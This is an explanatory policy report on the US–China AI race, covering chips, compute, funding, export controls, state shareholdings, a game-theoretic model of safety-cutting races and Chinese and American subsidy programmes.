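# Government funding, sanctions and the defence-contractor model in the AI race with China

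## The AI contest with China and the tools states use in it

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), largely through companies, and neither government trains the leading models itself. Each tries to help its domestic developers, and the US government also tries to slow those in China. They mostly use tools that governments have long applied to industries such as steel, aircraft and oil: subsidies, share purchases, procurement, trade restrictions and direct orders.

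### What a frontier AI company makes, and from what

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among the leaders in China. A model is a large file of numbers called weights, which a computer uses to turn a request into an answer, a piece of software or a series of actions. To train a model, the company runs huge quantities of text and practice tasks through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make better outputs more likely.

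Once a company has trained a model, it can keep the weights on servers it controls and charge for access, as the US leaders do with their best models. Or it can publish the weights as an "open-weight" model that anyone may download and run, as most of the leading Chinese developers do. A government can order a company to switch off a service, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

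Making and running these models takes chips, electricity, data, researchers and capital. Governments have some hold on all five, though a very unequal one.

Chips give states the most control over AI, because so few companies can make them. In 2025, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, the American designer Nvidia had about 85% of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC did about 90% of leading-edge chip fabrication, and the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used in it. These are a data vendor's round numbers, but the market is clearly concentrated, and a licence rule that binds a handful of firms reaches most of it. Governments can also act on the chips' owners after the sale. Most frontier developers rent their chips, according to *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group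 Epoch AI. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

AI data centres need large amounts of electricity. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Amazon and Anthropic's at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing load in November 2026, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego draws on average. Governments issue the permits and approve the grid connections, and in some places they also set the price. Chinese provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cover up to half the power bill of large data centres that use domestic chips, according to *China's AI compute centers*, a report by the consultancy Sinolytics. The central government also moves data centres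 to the country's interior through a project called East Data, West Compute. Its target for national computing capacity in 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations a second, according to Hanso (2025) in *More than Meets the AI*.

Data is much harder to restrict. Much of it is public text, and a newer source is the output of other companies' models. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, requires little more than an account with the stronger model's owner. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

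States use visas, university budgets and travel rules to influence where researchers work. The United States has long drawn talent from abroad, but its pull has weakened notably, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's annual AI Index.

The United States and China seem to differ most in capital. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, from the newsletter CIW, reports AI Index figures that put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The ratio overstates the difference because it leaves out money from Chinese state investment funds. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms have about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese developers therefore have less private money to fall back on, and state support can influence their decisions more.

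### Who is ahead at the end of 2026

American companies are in front. The best Chinese models, most of them open-weight, follow some months behind.

Estimates of how many months Chinese AI models trail American ones depend on the test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In Epoch AI's comparison, which runs to December 2025, every model at the top of that scale since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

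On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios wrote in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the release "reset the AI race overnight". It based this claim largely on results from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol there in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a web page that users see. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for general text and cost 40% less.

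But on harder tasks, Kimi K3 trailed the strongest US models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers set the model a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. On a second test, with 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, the best US models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The evaluation was small and covered only hacking skills, so it cannot settle whether the US still leads overall. But the blogger thezvi observed in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's broader index sat exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, which fits steady Chinese progress better than a vanished US lead.

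Some sources also give the gap as a percentage. CIW gives 2.7% on Arena in March 2026, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, gives around 3% in October. The Arena percentage has no fixed meaning because Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, and only the difference between two scores is informative. With top models rated at roughly 1,500 points, 2.7% is a difference of about 40 points, which means the higher-rated model wins about 56 of every 100 votes. This shows a modest but real preference among ordinary users and reveals little about how well the models do long or difficult work.

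The gap between open-weight and closed models, wherever they come from, is a rough check on the national gap, because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on the capabilities index since January 2026. For hacking skills, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a British government estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Together, the 2026 measurements suggest that Chinese models lag by four to eight months, and that the lag is shrinking on some tests.

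The gap in compute, the processing power used to train and run models, is far larger. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute put into use since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Smuggled chips made up perhaps a third of China's total through 2025.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest data centres, a 170-megawatt site in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, but about 18% of its electricity supply, so it has well under half as much computing power per megawatt. Chips, rather than electricity, limit the site's computing power.

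Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. By then, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and to get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a combined lead of about 99 times. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has nonetheless overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute inside China, at least on paper specifications, because official Nvidia sales there paused after the US government tightened its rules.

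A country with a seventh of its rival's compute can stay within months of it partly because training compute and capability do not rise in lockstep. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, nearly ninety times as many. The two models scored about the same, 139, on the capabilities index. The comparison somewhat favours DeepSeek, since R1 works through a problem at length before it answers and the version of Grok 3 in the comparison did not. Followers can also learn from published research and from the leader's outputs. But companies also need compute to serve customers and try out ideas, and the American leaders are adding it quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

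### Five tools

Governments act on these inputs, and on the finished models, in five main ways.

| Tool | Target | What the state gives or takes | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Domestic developers, chipmakers and data-centre operators | Gives grants, tax relief, cheap loans or cheap power | More investment at home than companies would make unaided |
| Shareholding | Domestic companies, often chipmakers that need a great deal of capital | Gives money; takes part of the ownership, sometimes with voting rights | Survival of a strategic supplier, and a say in it or a share of its profits |
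| Purchase | Domestic developers and cloud companies | Gives payment; takes products and services on terms it negotiates | Better tools for the state and steady income for the seller |
| Restriction of a foreign rival | Foreign developers and those who supply them | Takes away access to chips, software, customers or finance | Slower progress by the rival |
| Compulsion of a domestic company | Domestic developers and their suppliers | Takes away some freedom to choose customers, products or release dates | Use of the company's technology for state ends, or an end to a use the state thinks dangerous |

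Governments combine these tools. The provincial power discounts in China go to data centres that run on Chinese chips, so the same discount subsidises data centre operators and creates customers for Chinese chipmakers. State shareholdings can be hard to see. Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese designers of AI chips, are nominally private, but WireScreen traces their ownership to provincial investment vehicles and the "Big Fund", the central government's semiconductor fund.

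The same law can serve two of these purposes. Export controls usually restrict foreigners, but on 12 June 2026 the US government used one against Anthropic, an American developer, ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two new models. To comply, the company disabled both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department had lifted the order by 1 July, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

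### What "sanctions" means

Lawyers distinguish export controls, which restrict the supply of particular goods, software and services, from sanctions in the strict sense, which restrict dealings with a person, company or country. Under export controls, a seller needs a government licence to supply listed items to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. The US Commerce Department runs most of this system for commercial technology, including the Entity List of foreign organisations. Exports to organisations on the list need a licence, which the department usually refuses. Under sanctions, the US Treasury can freeze all of a target's property under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to do any business with the target.

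When the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, suppliers needed licences to sell it American technology, but the listing did not freeze its money or stop it from selling its own products abroad. A full Treasury freeze would have cut it off from most banks that handle dollars. Politicians and journalists call both measures sanctions. This report does the same from here on, but uses the specific name where the legal effect matters.

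### How the contest reached this point

- July 2017: China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan. It called for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department began to require licences for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment to make them. Earlier measures had mostly named individual companies, whereas this one covered a whole country. The department tightened the rules in each of the next three years.
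- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model on the 20th. It came close to the best American reasoning models at a far lower price, and a week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its stock market value in one day. Some people took R1 as proof that the chip controls had failed, others as a reason to tighten them.
- July 2025: The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which treated AI as a race that the United States had to win. The plan proposed faster permits for data centres, wider use of AI in the military, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of the chip controls.
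- February 2026: The Pentagon broke with Anthropic, until then one of its AI suppliers, over limits that the company set on military use of its models.

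## Why governments fund, buy from and restrict AI developers

Four arguments for these tools recur in the official documents of 2025 and 2026. The first is that private investors ignore what AI contributes to national security. The second is that a lead in AI may widen by itself, or win wars. The third is that dependence on a foreign supplier is dangerous. The fourth is that a country may gain more by keeping an input from a rival than it loses in sales. Each argument has its own premises, so refuting one does not refute the others.

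The two main documents are the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 and China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the Chinese legislature approved in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics compared them in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments. He counted 52 mentions of AI in the new Chinese plan, against six in the 2021 plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and use. They differ most over the role of the state. The US administration mainly wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Chinese planners want the state to help organise the supply of chips, computing power and data.

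### Security benefits that investors cannot charge for

A developer that guards its model weights against foreign spies protects the whole country but can charge only its own customers. Economists call such a benefit an externality and expect companies to supply too little of it. The case for public funding therefore depends on three premises: the security benefit is real, the company cannot charge for it, and the funding pays for work that would not otherwise happen.

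The US administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. It proposes a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. It also calls for data centres for military and intelligence work that can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

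Chinese planners go further in joining civilian and military needs. In the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, they promise that all major infrastructure will meet national defence requirements and that it will be easier for the armed forces to adopt civilian technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the plan's industries reflect priorities that civilian and military officials developed together, and they are to receive preferential finance.

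In the United States, the third premise should be tested hardest, because developers there can already raise so much money privately. The test is additionality, the share of an activity that happens only because the state paid for it.

If the US government gave its AI developers $10 billion, the grant would equal 3.5% of the country's private AI investment in 2025, which was $285.9 billion according to the AI Index. If investors would have financed four-fifths of the subsidised work anyway, only $2 billion of the grant would be new investment. Total investment would rise by 0.7%, and taxpayers would spend $5 for each extra dollar invested. The same grant in China would equal 81% of private investment, which was $12.4 billion according to the same index. If only a fifth of the work would have gone ahead without the grant, $8 billion would be new, total investment would rise by 65%, and each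 extra dollar would cost taxpayers $1.25.

The 20% and 80% are invented, and the Chinese total leaves out state investment funds, so the real contrast is smaller. Even so, a general subsidy to American frontier companies would mostly replace money they could get elsewhere. Public money adds more where there are few private backers. Much of the US plan fits this pattern. It includes proposals for academic computing, scientific datasets and methods of testing models, and leaves frontier training to the companies.

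Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China similarly argues in the DigiChina forum that the state can do little more to speed up research on Chinese chips, because the remaining obstacles are engineering problems. The state can still get more out of the hardware China already has, and on this view, spending on pooling computers achieves more than further spending on research. Only about 28% of Chinese computing use runs through the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, and many small data centres compete for the same scarce chips.

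Purchases need a different test. An army buying translation software should ask whether it is worth the price, not whether the developer would have written it anyway. That second question, additionality, matters again when officials defend a contract as support for the industry, which they often do. In April 2025 Xi Jinping listed government procurement among the policies that would help Chinese AI, Business Recorder reported, and the Five-Year Plan encourages agencies to buy computing services. The US plan includes agreements that give the Pentagon priority access to cloud computing in a national emergency, a clearer case of a purchase that the market would not make unprompted.

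### A lead that grows or wins wars

Donald Trump opens *Winning the Race* (2025), the White House's AI plan, by predicting that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power". The White House's web summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, describes a "race to achieve global dominance".

Chinese leaders are only slightly more restrained. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi stressed the importance of achieving superiority in AI, according to the translators' summary (CSET, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). The state newspaper China Daily presented the session as a bid for "first-mover advantage" (Cao, *Xi urges sound AI advancement*, 2025). In the Five-Year Plan, the leadership promises to develop "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" faster.

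This language mixes the claim that AI gives a decisive military advantage with the claim that a lead compounds, because a developer with better AI can use it to do AI research faster. Suppose American developers start seven months ahead and their tools let them work one and a half times as fast as their Chinese rivals. After a year, they have done work that would take their rivals 18 months, so their lead has grown to 13 months. The lead keeps growing only while the Chinese developers don't have the faster tools.

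The Chinese lag in public models has not widened in this way so far. In 2026 it is in line with the average of earlier years, though companies may hold larger leads in unreleased models. The mechanism is also unproven for research that is hard to grade. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents produced in a test of open-ended AI research, although AI has improved rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers.

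Beijing does not seem to have committed itself to the compounding claim. The Five-Year Plan does mention "exploring pathways towards general AI", meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes this as the first explicit reference to the idea in a major Chinese national policy document. Trivium reads the cautious verb "exploring" as a sign that the leadership doubts that today's methods are the only route, or is reluctant to build a strategy on a disputed concept.

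### Dependence on a foreign supplier

A government that fears being cut off from foreign suppliers will pay extra for a domestic one, much as a homeowner pays for insurance. Suppose a country spends $10 billion a year on foreign chips, and domestic chips of equal quality cost 30% more. Switching costs an extra $3 billion a year, which is worth paying if, for example, there is a one-in-ten chance each year of a cut-off that would do more than $30 billion of damage. Switching isn't worth the extra money if the foreign supplier is unlikely to stop selling, if other sellers could quickly replace it, or if the domestic product is so much worse that the country would fall behind even without an embargo.

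China makes this argument most openly. In EUCLERA's translation, its planners promise "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software, and an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software. They also plan for the government to buy more products that Chinese companies developed themselves.

American policy has given China more reason to pursue technological self-reliance. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials drafted the previous plan before the chip controls of 2022 to 2025, and that the new plan is much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks. But the ambition predates the controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese leaders first made "indigenous innovation" a national direction in 2006.

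The United States also depends on a foreign supplier, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The administration wants to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States and keep adversaries' products out of the computers, power supply and telecommunications that support domestic AI. It also wants to export American chips, models and software together to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", partly so that those countries do not come to depend on China.

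An ally can make the same argument about the United States. When Anthropic switched off two models after the US order of June 2026, an American company became the dangerous foreign supplier for anyone abroad who had built a business on them.

### Withholding an input from a rival

A country that denies a rival an input loses sales. A chipmaker, for example, loses revenue that would have helped pay for its next generation of chips. Denial is worthwhile only if the rival needs the input badly, cannot soon make it or buy it elsewhere, and suffers a setback worth more to the denying country than the lost sales.

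The US administration accepts this trade-off for computing power. Its Action Plan, as copied by AGORA, calls denying adversaries access to it "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". The plan's proposals also show where the administration expects gaps in the controls. It wants to explore location checks on chips to catch smuggling, and to control the components of chipmaking machines as well as whole machines. It also wants allies to adopt the same controls and not fill the orders that American companies give up, and it is prepared to use tariffs to persuade them. Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers is a separate empirical question. China is expanding its own export-control, investment and supply-chain review tools, according to the Congressional Research Service.

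Restriction is no longer the centre of American policy. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the Biden administration relied heavily on chip controls, whereas the Trump administration actively promotes American AI overseas. Promotion and restriction partly conflict, because any chip sold to a friendly country could be resold or rented to a Chinese company.

### A model of the race

All four arguments concern who gets ahead. Three researchers at Oxford asked instead what happens to safety when everyone tries to. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. It has five quantities:

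- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is the highest possible capability. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

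Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then works with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Suppose two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, µ and *e* are both 1, and both teams start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth about 0.8 and a loss is worth nothing, so the extra chance of winning raises the team's expected value by about 0.008. The cut also makes a disaster slightly more likely in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. The net gain is about 0.003, and the other team has the same reason to cut its own safety level.

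They keep cutting safety until a further cut would lose them as much as it gains, which happens at a safety level of 0.5. Neither can then do better by changing only its own safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The general formula for this case is *s* = µ/(*en*), capped at 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

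| Teams, enmity and µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk is lower when there is less enmity between teams and when the technology rewards skill over risk-taking. In these examples, it rises with the number of teams. Surprisingly, risk is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a close rival has a reason to cut corners on safety.

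When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level in the model is its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. Supporters of export controls can therefore argue that a bigger lead gives the leader more time for precautions, but a control that also raises enmity can make the leader less careful. For example, if a control widens the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but the quarrel over it raises enmity from 0.6 to 1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

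The results depend on the strong assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, that there is a single finish line, and that the winner takes everything. The real contest has no agreed finish line, and followers have repeatedly caught up within months. In the model, every team would choose full safety if nobody minded a rival's success. A reader who discussed the paper with Armstrong and colleagues on the forum LessWrong suggested that unsafe systems may also be ineffective, which would give developers a selfish reason to take some care. The same reader asked about adding a regulator, which the model lacks.

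### Objections to the race framing

Companies have used the race with China to argue against regulation. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece from before the 2024 US election, collects examples. Meta spent more than $85 million on a campaign through the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The technology investor Marc Andreessen said that officials who favoured regulation tended to change their position once China came up.

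These examples show that lobbyists find the argument useful. The contest may still be real, but the examples are a reason to check each claim that a particular rule would let China win. The Trump administration has since written the link between racing and deregulation into policy. Its Action Plan directs federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding.

China's Five-Year Plan promises stronger algorithm registration, transparency rules and security assessments, which complicates the usual argument against regulation, that domestic rules slow down only domestic developers. Chinese regulation may still be lighter in practice. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina forum that Chinese regulators often let a technology spread and step in once the harm is visible.

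The Oxford model also gives the defence less support than one might expect. In the earlier example, two teams know nothing about capabilities, and µ and *e* are both 1. If a regulator forces one team to keep its safety level at 0.9, the other team's best reply is to raise its own from 0.5 to 0.75, because it no longer needs to take such large risks to win. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 20%. The regulated team wins 36% of the time instead of 50%, but its chance of ending up with a working AI rises from 25% to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out this case, but the results follow from their assumptions.

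The free team gains more, though, rising from 25% to 48%. A government that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success would still refuse the rule, but the model does not include governments that hostile.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an AI race lowers the standard military systems have to meet. Engineers judge such systems against a risk threshold, the level of danger above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr and others developed these methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry alone is a poor reason to drop them. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now decide how much risk is acceptable,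 which elected bodies and regulators used to decide. They expect this to hurt the United States, because unreliable models in military systems make mistakes and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit.

Their case rests on history and engineering practice, but they have no accident figures for military AI. The administration can answer that it is funding research on robustness and better evaluations, and that a military that waits too long also takes a risk. This answer is incomplete because the Action Plan supports ways to measure risk but sets no level at which a system is too dangerous to use.

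The strongest objection to the race framing comes from people who expect AI to have large effects. Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit the speed of its effects more than capability will. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published earlier with the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Neither argument is about China, but if adoption is the main limit, a country that gets a model first can still fall behind a rival that adopts it faster. Suppose one army gets the best model today and needs 36 months to put it into service, while its rival gets an equally good model seven months later and needs 24. The rival is ready after 31 months, five months before the first army.

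The US administration partly agrees. It says the present bottleneck is slow adoption by large organisations rather than a shortage of models, and it devotes much of the Action Plan to training, testing and use inside government. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it less useful to deny anyone access and more important to be able to withstand misuse.

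A defender of the race framing can reply that some uses of AI need very little adoption. A small team can run a model that finds and exploits software flaws without retraining an army or rewriting its procedures. For such uses, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

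## Subsidies, loans and government shareholdings

Most public money for AI goes to chip factories, data centres and power supply, and relatively little goes directly to the companies that train models. China provides much of this money through state investment funds. The United States has relied on grants, tax relief and loans, and since August 2025 it has also taken shares in technology companies.

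Announced totals overstate what either government has spent. A government usually announces a total, later commits parts of it to particular funds or companies, and pays over several years, often only if the recipient meets conditions.

### Chinese investment funds

A government guidance fund is an investment fund that a Chinese ministry, province or city starts with some public money to attract more from state companies, banks and private investors. The fund's manager buys shares in companies in industries that officials have chosen, and hopes to sell them later at a profit. The subsidy usually lies in the terms on which the government invests. For example, a city might put in 2 billion yuan alongside 8 billion from other investors and promise to bear the first losses. If the fund then lost 1 billion yuan, the city would lose half its money and the other investors would lose nothing.

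Many Chinese government investment funds never reach their advertised size. The research firm Zero2IPO counted 2,107 government funds at the end of 2022, with a combined target of 12.84 trillion yuan. Investors had committed about half of that, 6.51 trillion. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments to stop setting up funds just to lure companies from elsewhere.

Even committed money can take years to reach companies. In October 2025 China's state-asset regulator launched a 51 billion yuan ($7.2 billion) fund for strategic industries, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)* (2025). The fund has five years to invest, or seven if extended, so it would spend an average of 7 to 10 billion yuan a year across all its industries.

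The Big Fund is China's main channel for state investment in chips. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, a total of about $98 billion, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. It has bought stakes in companies throughout the supply chain, including the chip manufacturer SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker NAURA. The third round has 19 state backers, among them the Ministry of Finance and six large state banks. In 2022 Chinese anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several of the people who ran the fund, including its head, Ding Wenwu.

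China set up a separate national AI fund in January 2025 with a registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. The third round of the Big Fund, the state chip fund, contributed 60 billion yuan of this, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported. That money is part of the chip fund's 344 billion yuan, so adding the two funds' figures counts it twice. The transfer only moved money between state funds, and the money becomes support for AI when the AI fund invests it in companies.

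The largest headline figure is for a venture fund that Chinese officials announced in March 2025. They expect it to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion), which GZERO Media reported would come from local governments and private firms over 20 years. That averages 50 billion yuan a year for several industries, much of it from outside the central budget. The government launched the fund in December 2025 with three regional funds of more than 50 billion yuan each.

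State investors also buy stakes in the leading model developers. In March 2025 state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, a Beijing developer. Moonshot's new shareholders in May 2026 included a Beijing city AI fund, a fund under the state-backed Shanghai Guosheng Group and the state telecoms company China Mobile, according to China Daily. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had refused outside money for years, but in May 2026 Fortune (2026) named the Big Fund as lead investor in the company's first outside round. China Daily described the fund as still in talks. DeepSeek closed the round in June at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), The Information reported. The May reports do not show how much of the final sum came from the state.

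A round of that size equals about 60% of the private AI investment that the AI Index recorded in China in 2025. But DeepSeek seems to have had enough willing investors, as its reported valuation rose from $10 billion in mid-April to at least $45 billion by 6 May. Private investors could probably have funded much of the same research. If so, the state's investment did more to give it a say in the company than to increase China's AI spending.

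### Vouchers and cheap power

Chinese cities also subsidise computing power. Compute vouchers cover part of a company's bill for renting it from an approved data centre. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year for model training. It pays up to half of a company's rental contract, or 60% for a start-up, capped at 10 million yuan per company.

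The 10 million yuan limit favours small companies. A Shenzhen start-up with a 10 million yuan contract can get 6 million back, while a large developer that spends 1 billion yuan can get no more than 10 million, or 1%. The vouchers may keep small companies going, but they hardly change the cost of training a frontier model. The annual totals are also maximums, since the city pays only when a company signs a contract and submits a claim.

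The power discounts that some provinces give to data centres with Chinese chips matter more to large sites. A 170-megawatt site, the size of Huawei's at Horinger, would use about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year if it ran continuously. At an assumed price of 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill would be about 745 million yuan, and a 50% discount would save the operator about 370 million yuan ($52 million).

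Much of this discount offsets the chips' inefficiency. Horinger needs about 2.6 times as much electricity as SpaceX's Colossus 2 to do the same work. If both sites had the same base price per kilowatt-hour, Horinger would still spend about 30% more on electricity per calculation after a 50% discount. The discount makes Chinese chips affordable enough to run that Huawei gains customers, but it does not make computing cheaper for Chinese developers than for their American rivals.

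### Grants, tax relief and loans in the United States

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $52 billion for the American chip industry, including $39 billion to help companies build and equip factories. A company that wins a grant signs an agreement with the Commerce Department and receives the money in instalments as it builds and starts production. By August 2025, the department had paid the chipmaker Intel only $2.2 billion of the roughly $7.9 billion it had awarded, according to Intel.

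The same law created a tax credit for chip factories. In July 2025 Congress raised it from 25% to 35% for factories that come into use from 2026, if construction starts by the end of 2026. A company that spends $10 billion on a qualifying factory can claim $3.5 billion, and it gets cash if it owes too little tax to use the full credit. Early estimates were that the credit would cost about $24 billion, according to Patterson and Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. But the credit has no ceiling, so the final cost depends on how much companies build.

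Data-centre owners get a different tax break, which since 2025 has let them deduct the whole cost of new servers from their taxable profit in the year they start using them. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $10 billion of servers saves $2.1 billion in the first year instead of over several years. It gives up the later deductions, so the benefit resembles an interest-free loan. Microsoft and Google benefit at once because they make large profits, while OpenAI, which loses money, benefits later or through cheaper rent. More than 30 states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax.

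Federal loans cost the budget much less than their face value because Congress sets aside only enough to cover expected losses. A House spending bill for 2027 would give the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies in critical industries, $216 million to support $2.16 billion in lending, according to Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). Reporting the $2.16 billion as "support" would overstate the subsidy tenfold.

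Loans can also help AI indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for 20 years. If the interest rate on the federal loan is 1.5 percentage points lower than on a private one, Constellation saves $15 million a year.

The government also provides land and faster permits for AI projects, while companies supply much of the capital. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where companies may build AI data centres and power plants at their own expense. Later that year it announced nine supercomputers at three national laboratories, paid for with public and private money. The largest, at Argonne near Chicago, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to CSET (2025).

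### What the studies of subsidies found

Nearly a quarter of the money that Chinese guidance funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms, according to ChinaTalk. Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, compared such investments with private ones. State funds had put about $184 billion into some 9,600 AI firms. The state funds spread their money over more of the country than private funds did and chose firms with weaker records, but those firms later grew faster than the ones private funds picked. Private investors also tended to invest in a company after the state had.

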